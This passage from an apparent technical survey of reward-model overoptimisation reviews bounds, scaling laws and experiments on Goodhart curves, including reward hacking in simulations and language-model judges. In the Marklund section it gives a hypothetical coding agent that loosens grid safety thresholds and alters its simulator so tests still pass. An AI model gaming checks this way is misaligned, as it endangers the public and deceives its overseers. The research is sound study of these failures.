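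A reward model with a low test error meets this definition. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most ε times the variance of the true reward, the correlation is at least 1 − ε. In the three-answer case, ε is 0.036, so the correlation must be at least 0.964, and it is in fact 0.982.

How much true reward can such a proxy deliver? Standardise both rewards by subtracting their averages under the reference policy and dividing by their standard deviations. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Now split the proxy in two:

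Z̃ = rZ + W

The remainder W averages zero under the reference policy, is uncorrelated with Z there, and has a variance of 1 − r². Averaging both sides under a new policy π gives

proxy gain = r × true gain + average of W under π

with both gains in standard deviations. The proxy gain can mislead only to the extent that the average of W grows. Let μ be the occupancy measure, scaled so that it totals 1. Since W averages zero under the reference policy, its average under π is

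Σ (μ_π − μ_ref) · W

Multiplying and dividing each term by √μ_ref and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits a sum of products by the sizes of the two lists, gives

average of W under π ≤ √(1 − r²) · √χ², where χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

This χ² is the *chi-squared divergence* of the new policy from the reference policy. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the two agree. It becomes very large when the new policy often does what the reference policy rarely did. Substituting it into the previous equation yields Laidlaw and colleagues' bound, which holds for any policy that avoids situations the reference policy never reaches:

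true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

In the three-answer case the bound works out as follows, with gains in standard deviations.

| Policy | χ² | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| 98.7% A, 1.3% C | 1.12 | 1.02 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Always C | 999 | 2.98 | −3.01 | −2.99 |

For the policy that always gives C, the guarantee is almost exact, because nearly all of the remainder W is on C. The middle row shows the policy with the highest guaranteed gain, which a designer could find by maximising the proxy minus a suitable multiple of √χ². Its true reward is 0.974, compared with at most 0.885 under a KL penalty of any strength. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more common an answer has become, whereas chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. Always giving C has about 10 times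 the KL divergence of always giving A, and about 32 times the √χ².

A positive r also explains why the true reward rises at first. On the natural-gradient path described earlier, the true reward changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, so the first step increases it. The definition does not constrain this covariance under later policies.

In practice, the bound can be too cautious to use. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both rewards, yet no policy has a guaranteed gain above zero. Maximising the bound still can't leave the designer worse off than the reference policy, because that policy has a guaranteed gain of exactly zero.

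The other weakness is that setting the penalty requires knowing r. In a test on 500 answers from the reference policy, there is a 61% chance that C never appears, in which case the measured correlation is 1 and the recommended penalty is zero. An error too rare to appear in the reward model's training data can also be missing from the sample used to estimate r.

### Why small changes in action can go a long way

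Developers who train language models usually penalise changes in action probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues' bound uses occupancies instead, because small changes in actions can add up to a large change in where a policy ends up.

Suppose a policy starts in a safe state and at each step has a 1% chance of moving to a bad state, which it can't leave. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends about half of its discounted time in the bad state. Doubling the chance to 2% raises that share to about two thirds, though the KL divergence between the action probabilities in the safe state is only 0.004 nats. If the discount factor approaches 1 and both chances shrink in proportion to its distance from 1, the divergence goes to zero but the shift from a half to two thirds remains. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that penalties on action probabilities can't give a general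 guarantee. For any divergence in a broad family, and however steeply the penalty rises, there is an environment with an r-correlated proxy in which some policy improves the penalised objective but lowers the true reward.

Their simulation of diabetes treatment has this structure. The proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin, so the policy learns to give slightly less of it each time. Each decision is much like the reference policy's, but the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

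The distinction disappears when a language model gives one answer to one prompt, because occupancy is then just the probability of each answer. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the distinction to matter for language models that hold long conversations or use tools.

They tested the penalties in five environments. In the traffic simulation, the proxy is average speed, and a policy optimised for it used self-driving cars to block motorway on-ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. In the pandemic simulation, the proxy leaves out the political cost of some decisions. In a small gridworld, a robot that waters tomatoes gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, because every tomato appears watered from there. In the language-model task, a small reward model is the proxy and a larger one stands in for the true reward. In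 all five environments, the proxy and the true reward were correlated under the reference policy.

| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
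| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Each entry is the median true reward over five training runs. Training on the proxy without a penalty gave a true reward far below the reference policy's in every environment. The glucose results are the clearest evidence for penalising changes in occupancy rather than in actions. There, the χ² penalty on occupancy closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, while the KL penalty on actions left the patient slightly worse off than under the reference policy. In the pandemic simulation, the χ² penalty on occupancy closed only 11% of the gap.

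The case for χ² over KL is weaker. In the language-model task the χ² penalty's advantage is 0.13, but the KL runs varied by 0.27. In the pandemic simulation the best result, −10.24, came from a KL penalty on the states the policy visits. The table also shows each penalty only at its best strength, and a designer who can't measure the true reward wouldn't know which strength to pick. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train a language model on the "true" reward because it is itself a reward model, which policies could exploit with enough optimisation.

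### How the size of the fall depends on the reward model

Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments remain the standard measurement of the Goodhart curve in language models. Gao and colleagues modelled the gain as d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. Both formulas separate an initial slope from a later decline, whose size depends on β. They attribute the decline mostly to outputs outside the reward model's training distribution. If they are right, better reward models should have a smaller β.

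Larger reward models delayed and reduced the losses from over-optimisation. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, the policy had 1.2 billion, and the proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion. When each proxy was trained on 90,000 comparisons, larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, and the coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of size. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted proxies of every size, so larger proxies didn't make the early gains any steeper per unit of distance.

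Small changes in β have a large effect on the peak. Under the reinforcement learning formula, the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is β times d. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak gain is 1.8, at a KL divergence of 20 nats. Cutting β by a fifth, to 0.32, moves the peak to 70 nats and raises the gain to 2.7.

More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Training for four passes through 2,000 comparisons gave the same gold score as training for one, but a single pass through 8,000 comparisons improved it substantially. This fits an explanation based on coverage, since repeating the same comparisons adds no information about the answers missing from the data.

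In a comparison of only two policy sizes, size mattered less than expected. The policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation. Both peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although one might expect the more capable policy to find the reward model's mistakes sooner.

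During reinforcement learning, policies at the same KL divergence had the same gold score with or without a KL penalty, so adding the penalty had the same effect on that score as stopping early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

### More accurate judges, worse training

Many reward models now compare two answers and give their verdict as text, sometimes after reasoning, instead of producing a score. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested such judges on short stories. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by votes, used it as the gold judge, and trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on its verdicts. "Thinking" judges reasoned before answering and were trained by reinforcement learning, while "answer-only" judges were trained to imitate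 the verdicts. Each judge then supervised a policy that wrote two stories for each prompt. The judge chose one, and training made the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

On a fixed set of human-written stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did at every size, but they were usually worse for training policies. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average advantage across all eight was 126 Elo points, equivalent to winning about two thirds of direct comparisons. Training a judge for longer didn't always produce better policies either. One thinking judge was 79.2% accurate after 250 steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy.

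One run shows the Goodhart curve. Between steps 320 and 460, a policy trained against a thinking judge saw its rating from that judge rise from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. With a drop that large, the gold judge would pick the earlier policy's stories over the later one's about 85% of the time.

These results complicate a hypothesis of Gao and colleagues, who had weak evidence that reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to optimisation. Their reward models differed in size and amount of data but shared a training method. Raychev and colleagues changed the method, which may also have changed the kinds of story the judges got wrong. Two judges with the same error rate can push a policy in different directions if they make errors on different pairs. Raychev and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but did not measure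 it. Their thinking and answer-only judges differed in training method as well as format, so the comparison can't show that reasoning itself was the problem.

They also treat their scaling laws cautiously, calling the fits descriptive and making no predictions from them. A regression on judge and policy size accounts for 95% of the variation in gold ratings, and associates each doubling of an answer-only judge's size with 136 Elo points. But it fits six coefficients to 16 runs, with no repeated runs to measure chance variation, and the gold judge that supplied the ratings also selected the checkpoints. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they offer no law in terms of KL divergence, because the surviving KL data had been smoothed and includes negative values, which are impossible for a true KL divergence.

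The gold judge is another weak point. It agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of held-out pairs of human-written stories. But by the time one policy reached its peak rating under an answer-only judge, 94% of its stories had the same opening line, so the gold judge was scoring text unlike anything in its training data. The gold judge also belongs to the same model family as the smaller judges and is itself answer-only, which may have favoured the answer-only side. A different judge, given 80 pairs of stories from the peak checkpoints, preferred the answer-only side in 42, no better than chance. The fall in gold ratings is solid evidence that the two judges' ratings diverged, but much weaker evidence that the stories got worse for human readers.

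### Other shapes of curve

Optimising an imperfect reward model does not always produce a gain followed by a loss. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) list four possible results of best-of-n: steady gain, a gain followed by a loss, immediate decline, and a decline followed by a recovery, which they call "reward grokking".

All four can arise when the reference policy's answers are ranked by proxy score and divided into the bottom half, the top 1%, and those in between. The curve depends on the average true reward in each group.

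| Average true reward: bottom half, middle, top 1% | n = 1 | n = 5 | n = 50 | n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 0.5, 0, 1 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

The winner usually comes from the middle group when n = 5 and nearly always from the top 1% when n = 500. The last two rows show that a small n is not always the cautious choice. A designer who tests the last row's proxy with only five samples will discard it, although it works very well with 500.

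Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem, headed "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", that the true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. The heading is too strong, since only one of their four shapes is the Goodhart curve. The statement is also too strong, because the true reward can turn more than once. If the top 0.01% of answers in the second row of the table were good after all, with a true reward of 1, the average would peak at about 0.93 with 6 samples, fall below 0.06 near 450, and climb back to 0.99 by 50,000. In general, the curve turns at most as often as true quality does along the ranking.

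The differences in shape also appeared with trained reward models. Khalaf and colleagues trained small proxy reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold reward model, in some cases with 25% label noise added, and applied best-of-n to 12,600 answers for each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. When the proxy conflicted with the gold model from the start, the best option was not to select.

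### Does distance cause the failure?

The derivation of the bound implies that the average of W grows only if the policy moves towards answers that the proxy overrates. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not enough to make a reward model fail, although KL and chi-squared divergence limit how much harm a proxy can do. Chi-squared divergence gives the worst case, in which all of the movement is towards overrated answers.

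Moving far from the reference policy does no harm when the proxy is right about the answers the new policy gives. If C in the three-answer case were really worth 2, as the proxy indicates, and nothing else changed, always giving C would still have a KL divergence of 6.9 nats and a chi-squared divergence of 999 from the reference policy, but it would raise the true reward from 0.5 to 2.

A proxy can also fail close to home. In the earlier example of one decision with three equally common actions, the proxy rewards were (1.1, 1, −2) and the true rewards (1, 3, −4). The correlation under the reference policy is 0.95, and neither reward model nor tester could have missed any of the actions. Yet best-of-n starts to lose true reward after three samples, at a KL divergence of only 0.38 nats. The cause is a wrong ranking of two ordinary actions, which more coverage of rare answers would do nothing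 to correct. (Under heavy-tailed error, as Kwa and colleagues showed, even a tiny KL divergence leaves room for enormous proxy gains with almost no true gain.)

The experiments also count against distance as the cause. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the gold score peaked higher, and at a far larger KL divergence, under reinforcement learning than under best-of-n. If distance caused the harm, both methods should have peaked at the same distance. Their results look much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Raychev and colleagues varied how tightly training held the policy to its reference. The loosest setting produced the highest gold rating, 1,122 against 357 for the tightest, even though its policy had moved much further on their imperfect KL scale, but those runs may have ended before the harm began.

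Gold scores for single prompts are more erratic than the averages. Gao and colleagues give the answers that best-of-n selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the selected answer was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With 30,000 samples, it was a description of a pothole, which scored 0.55, so the gold score was highest at the greatest distance. The pothole answer also scored higher than the correct one, which shows that the gold model is itself flawed.

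Distance is still a useful warning within one training method, because it indicates how much of the policy's output the reward model's data no longer cover. Retraining the reward model on the policy's current answers would separate the two explanations, since it fills the gap in the data but leaves the policy as far from its starting point as before. Gao and colleagues worked out what should happen if each retraining resets the curve. Splitting a distance d into k equal legs, with a new reward model for each, gives a total gain of

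d(α − β log d + β log k)

The peak is then k times as high and occurs at k times the distance d. This assumes that α and β stay the same from one reward model to the next and that the distances add. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down for very short legs, and left the experiment to future work.

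## How much a proxy can convey about the true reward

A reward model cannot hold more information about people's preferences than its training data provide. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons make a reward model safer to optimise, but they had no clean formula for the effect. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one by considering the maximum true reward that any policy could gain from a given number of comparisons.

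### A ceiling on the gain

Their model has a large stock of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. Developers collect M comparisons, choosing the pairs without knowing anything about the rewards or the prompt to come. The reference policy knows nothing about the rewards either, so its answers are of average quality. If K is the KL budget in nats, then

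gain in true reward ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The bound combines two limits, one from the budget and one from the data.

The budget limit follows from a standard inequality. For any quantity f, the average of f under a new policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the old policy. Let f be the reward's distance above its mean, multiplied by some positive number t. Under the reference policy the reward is normal, so the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

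gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The data limit comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than choose the best of N = 1 + 2pM options, which are the compared answers that suit the prompt and one average answer. Let R be an answer's distance above the mean reward. The largest of the N values of e^(tR) can't exceed their sum, which averages N · e^(t²σ²/2). Taking logarithms and choosing the best t again gives a limit of σ√(2 log N).

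The product pM is the number of effective comparisons, those that bear on a given prompt.

| Effective comparisons | Data ceiling, in standard deviations | KL budget at which the data become the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 7.6 nats |
| 10,000 | 4.5 | 9.9 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.9 | 12.2 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 5.4 | 14.5 nats |

A thousand times as much data raises the ceiling by only 1.5 standard deviations. Based on the last column, Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation with no chance of further gain.

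A constructed case comes close to the formula, which shows that the formula has the right shape. With a million comparisons, developers can compare every pair among 1,414 answers and learn their full ranking. If all of those answers suit the prompt, the best is on average 3.3 standard deviations above the mean, compared with a ceiling of 5.4. A knockout tournament would find the best of a million and one answers, which averages 4.9 standard deviations above the mean, but it chooses later pairs based on earlier results, which the model rules out. The same square-root-of-a-logarithm growth holds when people's choices are noisy and follow the Bradley–Terry model, because the noise averages out over each answer's many comparisons.

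### Fitting the ceiling to trained reward models

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the true reward. It labelled up to 300,000 comparisons, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on growing portions of this data, starting from 600 comparisons. They applied each proxy to 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each and recorded the highest true reward it reached under both best-of-n and an idealised form of training with a KL penalty.

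A straight line in √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak true reward across all three proxy sizes and both methods. For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, it explained 99%, compared with 80% for a line in √M and 57% for a line in M. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the figure for √(log M) fell to 95% or 96%.

These figures are strong evidence that the returns to data diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fits about as well, and slightly better when the labels are noisy. The two forms are hard to tell apart because log M and its square root have a squared correlation of 0.998 over the tested range. The tests did favour the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless.

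The experiment also supports the formula better than it supports the model behind it. In the model, comparisons are useful only for the answers that appear in them. The 128 test prompts and their answers were new, so if the model were literally true, the proxies would have gained nothing. They gained because a neural network generalises from one text to similar ones. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough measure of this generalisation, so "answer" in the model has to mean something more like a kind of answer. True rewards weren't normally distributed either. For the four prompts the researchers examined, the distribution had a longer tail at the low end.

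The fitted lines describe only the peak's height, and their slope and intercept are free parameters, so the fits don't test the constant in the bound or the advice about how the KL budget should grow.

### Why a ceiling doesn't imply a fall

A policy that has used up the information in its proxy could stop improving without getting worse. True reward never falls in Aouad and colleagues' construction, where the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons. A policy that relies only on those comparisons therefore has the same average true reward as proxy reward, so raising one raises the other.

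True reward can fall only if the proxy gives scores that the data don't justify. Suppose comparisons cover half of a model's answers, and the proxy correctly scores these as 1 or −1 in equal numbers. Comparisons don't cover the other half, whose true reward also averages 0. A cautious proxy scores all of these uncompared answers as 0. A faulty proxy scores a random one in 50 of them as 2 and the rest as 0.

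| n | True reward, cautious proxy | True reward, faulty proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The two proxies contain the same information about the true reward. Anyone who knew that a score of 2 was meaningless could replace it with 0 and recover the cautious proxy. This information limits how high the true reward can rise during optimisation, but its later fall depends on whether the scores are higher than the information justifies.

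Even with the faulty proxy, true reward falls only to its starting level, because an answer nobody has compared is, on average, as good as one from the reference policy. True reward would fall below that level if the proxy's errors favoured bad answers, or if the starting policy were already much better than an arbitrary alternative. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy study the second case.

### When almost every outcome is bad

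*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies a setting in which the true reward depends only on a policy's *outcome*, meaning the whole course of events it leads to. The designer fixes a proxy before the agent learns how its environment works. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

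Marklund and colleagues use two baselines to define catastrophic performance. The *contemporary value* is the expected true reward of the best policy anyone could choose without information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network, for example, would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value* is the expected true reward when a fully capable agent optimises a reward function chosen with equally little information. A robot controlled by this agent might rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary function of its camera images. They assume that the primordial value is far lower, and they call performance catastrophic if it falls below some threshold between the two.

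The last ingredient is *attainability*, the highest probability with which any policy can bring about a given outcome, averaged over the environments the designer thinks possible. It is tiny for a detailed course of events.

Theorem 1 then gives the least information, in bits, that a proxy must contain about the true reward if the agent's expected true reward is to reach the threshold:

information ≥ (1 / highest attainability) · D( threshold ‖ primordial value + s/2 )

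Here s is the standard deviation of the true reward under the primordial baseline, and D(a ‖ b) is the KL divergence, in bits, of a coin that lands heads with probability a from one that lands heads with probability b. The theorem assumes that outcomes have independent, identically distributed rewards, and that which outcomes are attainable is independent of which are good.

A simple example shows where the formula comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is safe, with a true reward of 1, and the rest are unsafe, with a true reward of 0. We divide all the outcomes at random into a million lists of equal size, and the environment makes one list attainable. The agent will bring about the outcome on that list with the highest proxy reward.

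The designer doesn't know which list it will be. For the agent to reach a safe outcome half the time, the proxy must therefore rank a safe outcome first on about half of the million lists. Raising the chance of a safe winner on a single list from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least

0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.001) + 0.5 · log₂(0.5 / 0.999) ≈ 3.98 bits

Because the rewards are independent, information about one list is no help with any other, and the costs add up to about 4 million bits. Perfecting half of the lists and ignoring the rest would cost even more, about 5 million. (The general formula, which includes the term s/2, gives a looser minimum of about 2 million.)

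A person's choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 4 million comparisons to convey 4 million bits (half a megabyte). That is 13 times as many comparisons as in Aouad and colleagues' largest dataset. The total depends mainly on attainability. It rises to 40 million bits if outcomes are ten times less attainable, but only to 5.6 million if safe outcomes are ten times rarer.

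Meeting the minimum doesn't make a proxy safe. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite world in which people rate every state between 0 and 1. If no state is rated 1, a proxy that is wrong about a single state can be catastrophic under unlimited optimisation. In their example, a program controls two railway switches, and people value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last being a crash. If the proxy is right about the first three but scores the crash as 1, the program will choose the crash. In a world with a million states, a proxy with one such error would contain almost all the information about the true reward.

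Perfect states offer some protection because no proxy score can exceed 1. If people's ratings take at least three different values, a proxy that is certain to lead to the worst result must give the wrong score to every perfect state and one other state. But Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy that merely gives a disaster the same score as the perfect states could still lead to the disaster.

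### Why random behaviour is safe and optimised behaviour isn't

Solving the toy case for other amounts of information gives the best result a fully capable agent could achieve.

| Information in the proxy | Highest possible chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
| 100,000 bits | 2.9% |
| 1 million bits | 17% |
| 4 million bits | 50% |
| 8.5 million bits | 90% |
| 10 million bits | 100% |

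Suppose also that nine policies in ten lead to safe outcomes. Safe outcomes can still be rare, because many policies can lead to the same outcome, just as countless ways of twitching leave a robot on the floor. A policy chosen at random is then safe 90% of the time. A capable agent, however, chooses by outcome, regardless of how many policies lead to it. With a million bits of guidance it does far better than with none, but it is still safe at most 17% of the time. It needs 8.5 million bits to be as safe as a randomly chosen policy.

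Marklund and colleagues illustrate this with a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. An agent acting at random would struggle to get any change accepted, let alone cause a blackout. A highly capable agent, rewarded for few outages and for passing simulation tests, could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and then alter the simulator so the tests still pass. The designer could forbid both tricks after seeing them, but there would be too many others to list in advance.

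The model's assumption that random behaviour is safe fits some settings better than others. It fits coding better than running a chemical plant, because random keystrokes seldom produce working code, whereas opening and closing valves at random could be disastrous.

Limiting the agent's capability can restore a gain. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that maximises λ times the expected proxy reward, minus the KL divergence from a random choice among the best uninformed policies, so λ measures optimisation pressure. Their Theorem 3, called Goldilocks' Law, shows that for any positive number of bits, however small, some proxy that conveys at most that much information about the true reward yields a gain at some λ. The theorem requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they perform.

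The proxy in the proof is a small multiple η of the true reward plus independent noise. As λ rises from zero, true reward initially grows at a rate of η times the variance of true reward among the starting policies. This is the covariance rule from the geometric account, applied at the starting point. If nine in ten of the starting policies are safe, the variance is 0.09. The theorem doesn't show that every proxy has a useful range of λ, or that the gain is large enough to matter.

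The resulting curve is easy to compute in a small example. Suppose 90% of the starting policies lead to an ordinary, safe outcome with a proxy reward of 1. Another 9.9% lead to unsafe outcomes with a proxy reward of 0, and the remaining 0.1% lead to an unsafe outcome that the proxy mistakenly scores as 3.

| λ | Average proxy reward | Chance of a safe outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.98 | 95% |
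| 2 | 1.10 | 93% |
| 3 | 1.61 | 69% |
| 5 | 2.92 | 4% |

Under low optimisation pressure, the agent mostly avoids the unsafe outcomes that the proxy scores correctly. It favours the one unsafe outcome that the proxy scores too highly when the pressure is high, and the result is much worse than with no optimisation.

### A different baseline for catastrophe

Marklund and colleagues have since replaced both baselines. The primordial value depends on what a capable agent would do with an arbitrary goal. Using it to define catastrophe therefore builds in a substantial assumption about the environment, which is part of what a theorem about catastrophe should prove. The value of random actions is also unreliable, for the reason shown in the chemical plant example.

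In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues use *baseline value*, the value if nobody deploys the agent, and *orthogonal value*, the value of a course of events unrelated to the designer's preferences. To count as unrelated, the course of events must be statistically independent of the true reward and have the shortest possible description as a computer program. An example in the building game Minecraft would be filling every cell of the world with a random block. This would erase any city the players had built but would hardly ever produce the buildings the designer most detests, so orthogonal value is well above the worst case.

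Performance V is then η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if

V ≤ η · (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) · (baseline value)

In the gridworld example, the baseline value is 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0. A return of 7.7 is a slight loss, with η about 0.01, whereas a return of 3.9 means the agent has lost half of the baseline value.

The change makes little difference to the toy case. Any outcome chosen independently of the true reward is safe with probability 0.001, so the orthogonal value equals the old primordial value. If leaving the agent switched off gives a safe outcome 90% of the time, the threshold of 0.5 corresponds to η = 0.44, and the proxy still needs 4 million bits. In less symmetrical environments, the two definitions can give different results. Showing that an underinformed proxy leads to catastrophe in the new sense requires deriving how badly a capable agent would do, because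 the definition no longer specifies this.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Theorem 1 depends heavily on the assumption that rewards are independent. If each of infinitely many outcomes has its own independent reward, the true reward contains an infinite amount of information and has no short summary. If a designer could instead write down a rule for the true reward in 10,000 bits, those bits would convey it completely, no matter how hard any single outcome was to attain. The theorem therefore applies to human preferences only to the extent that they cannot be compressed.

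Marklund and colleagues partly address this in Theorem 2, where outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group share one reward, and rewards are independent between groups, so learning the reward of one outcome reveals it for the whole group. The formula stays the same, except that attainability is now the chance of reaching any outcome in the group.

They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable in the same environments. If either all or none of a group's outcomes are attainable, the group is no more likely to be attainable than a single member, and the minimum in the toy case is still 4 million bits. But if outcomes in a group are attainable independently, the minimum falls to about 4,000 bits with 1,000 outcomes in each group. With a million in each, at least one member is attainable 63% of the time, and the minimum is about 6 bits. Six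 bits might not be enough in practice, but the theorem would no longer give any reason to think that a safe proxy is out of reach.

Near-copies of one outcome, such as two runs of the energy grid that differ by a timestamp, are surely attainable together. But a broad group such as "the grid keeps running much as it does today" is attainable in almost any environment, since leaving things alone achieves it. The present state also carries much information about what people want. As Marklund and colleagues observe in their later paper, people have shaped the world to suit themselves and continue to improve it, and human preferences evolved to fit conditions on Earth, such as the level of oxygen. An objective that penalised departures from the present state could use this information without spelling it out. Theorem 1 doesn't cover such objectives, because it assumes the proxy depends on the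 environment only through the true reward.

The theorem also assumes a perfect optimiser, which knows its environment completely and finds the best of infinitely many policies. Developers usually train a language model for a limited time, often with a penalty for moving away from its reference policy, and then deploy it with fixed weights. Such training is closer to the middle rows of the table for λ than to the unlimited case. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a deployed model of this kind isn't explicitly optimising an objective, and leave open when it might behave as if it were.

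The assumption that the objective is fixed may matter most. In the toy case, the designer has to prepare a million lists only because the proxy must be complete before anyone knows which list will be attainable. If the designer could wait until the agent had found this out, about 4 bits would be enough instead of 4 million. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, makes the same point with the story of King Midas, in which a genie grants the king's wish that everything he touches turn to gold. The genie could have avoided disaster by asking, before doing much damage, whether the king meant food as well.

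## What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

Many proxies score some features of an outcome correctly and ignore the rest. King Midas, for example, was right that gold is valuable, but his wish left out food. Ignoring a feature does no harm if the feature stays as it was. But when measured and unmeasured features compete for the same limited resource, such as time, money or the length of an answer, optimising the proxy takes that resource away from the unmeasured features.

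### A budget that runs out

Suppose an agent can put up to 1 unit of effort in total into two features. The true reward is the sum of the square roots of the two efforts, so each feature has diminishing returns. The proxy counts only the first square root. The agent starts with 0.2 units of effort on each feature and puts the unused 0.6 into the first before taking any from the second.

| Stage | Effort on first | Effort on second | Proxy reward | True reward |
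|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| No spare effort left | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| Half of the second feature's effort moved | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| All of it moved | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

While there is spare effort, the proxy's omission is harmless, because the first feature can improve without taking effort from the second. This changes once all the effort is in use, much as a policy changes direction when it reaches a boundary of the occupancy polytope. From then on, each small unit of effort moved from the second feature to the first raises the true reward by 0.56 through the first feature and lowers it by 1.12 through the second.

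The true reward can also peak after the budget binds. If the agent starts with an effort of 0.1 on the first feature and 0.6 on the second, the budget binds when the efforts reach 0.4 and 0.6, and the true reward keeps rising until they are equal. The true reward therefore falls only if the budget binds and the neglected feature is worth more at the margin than the measured one.

### How far the true reward can fall

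Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study a general version of this problem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A state s of the world has L attributes, and the true reward U rises with each of them. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 limits which states are possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so more of one eventually means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The proxy rises with each of J < L of these attributes and ignores the rest. The agent gradually changes the state so that the proxy approaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit if it has none.

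Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends at its lower bound. Otherwise the agent could lower one of them further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy.

Their second theorem gives the condition for an unlimited loss. For every level u, the possible states with a true reward of at least u must form a *compact* set, which here means that they don't extend to infinity in any direction. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable. This condition holds if and only if optimisation eventually brings the true reward down to u or below for every incomplete proxy, unmentioned attribute and level u, provided that the attribute's lower bound is low enough.

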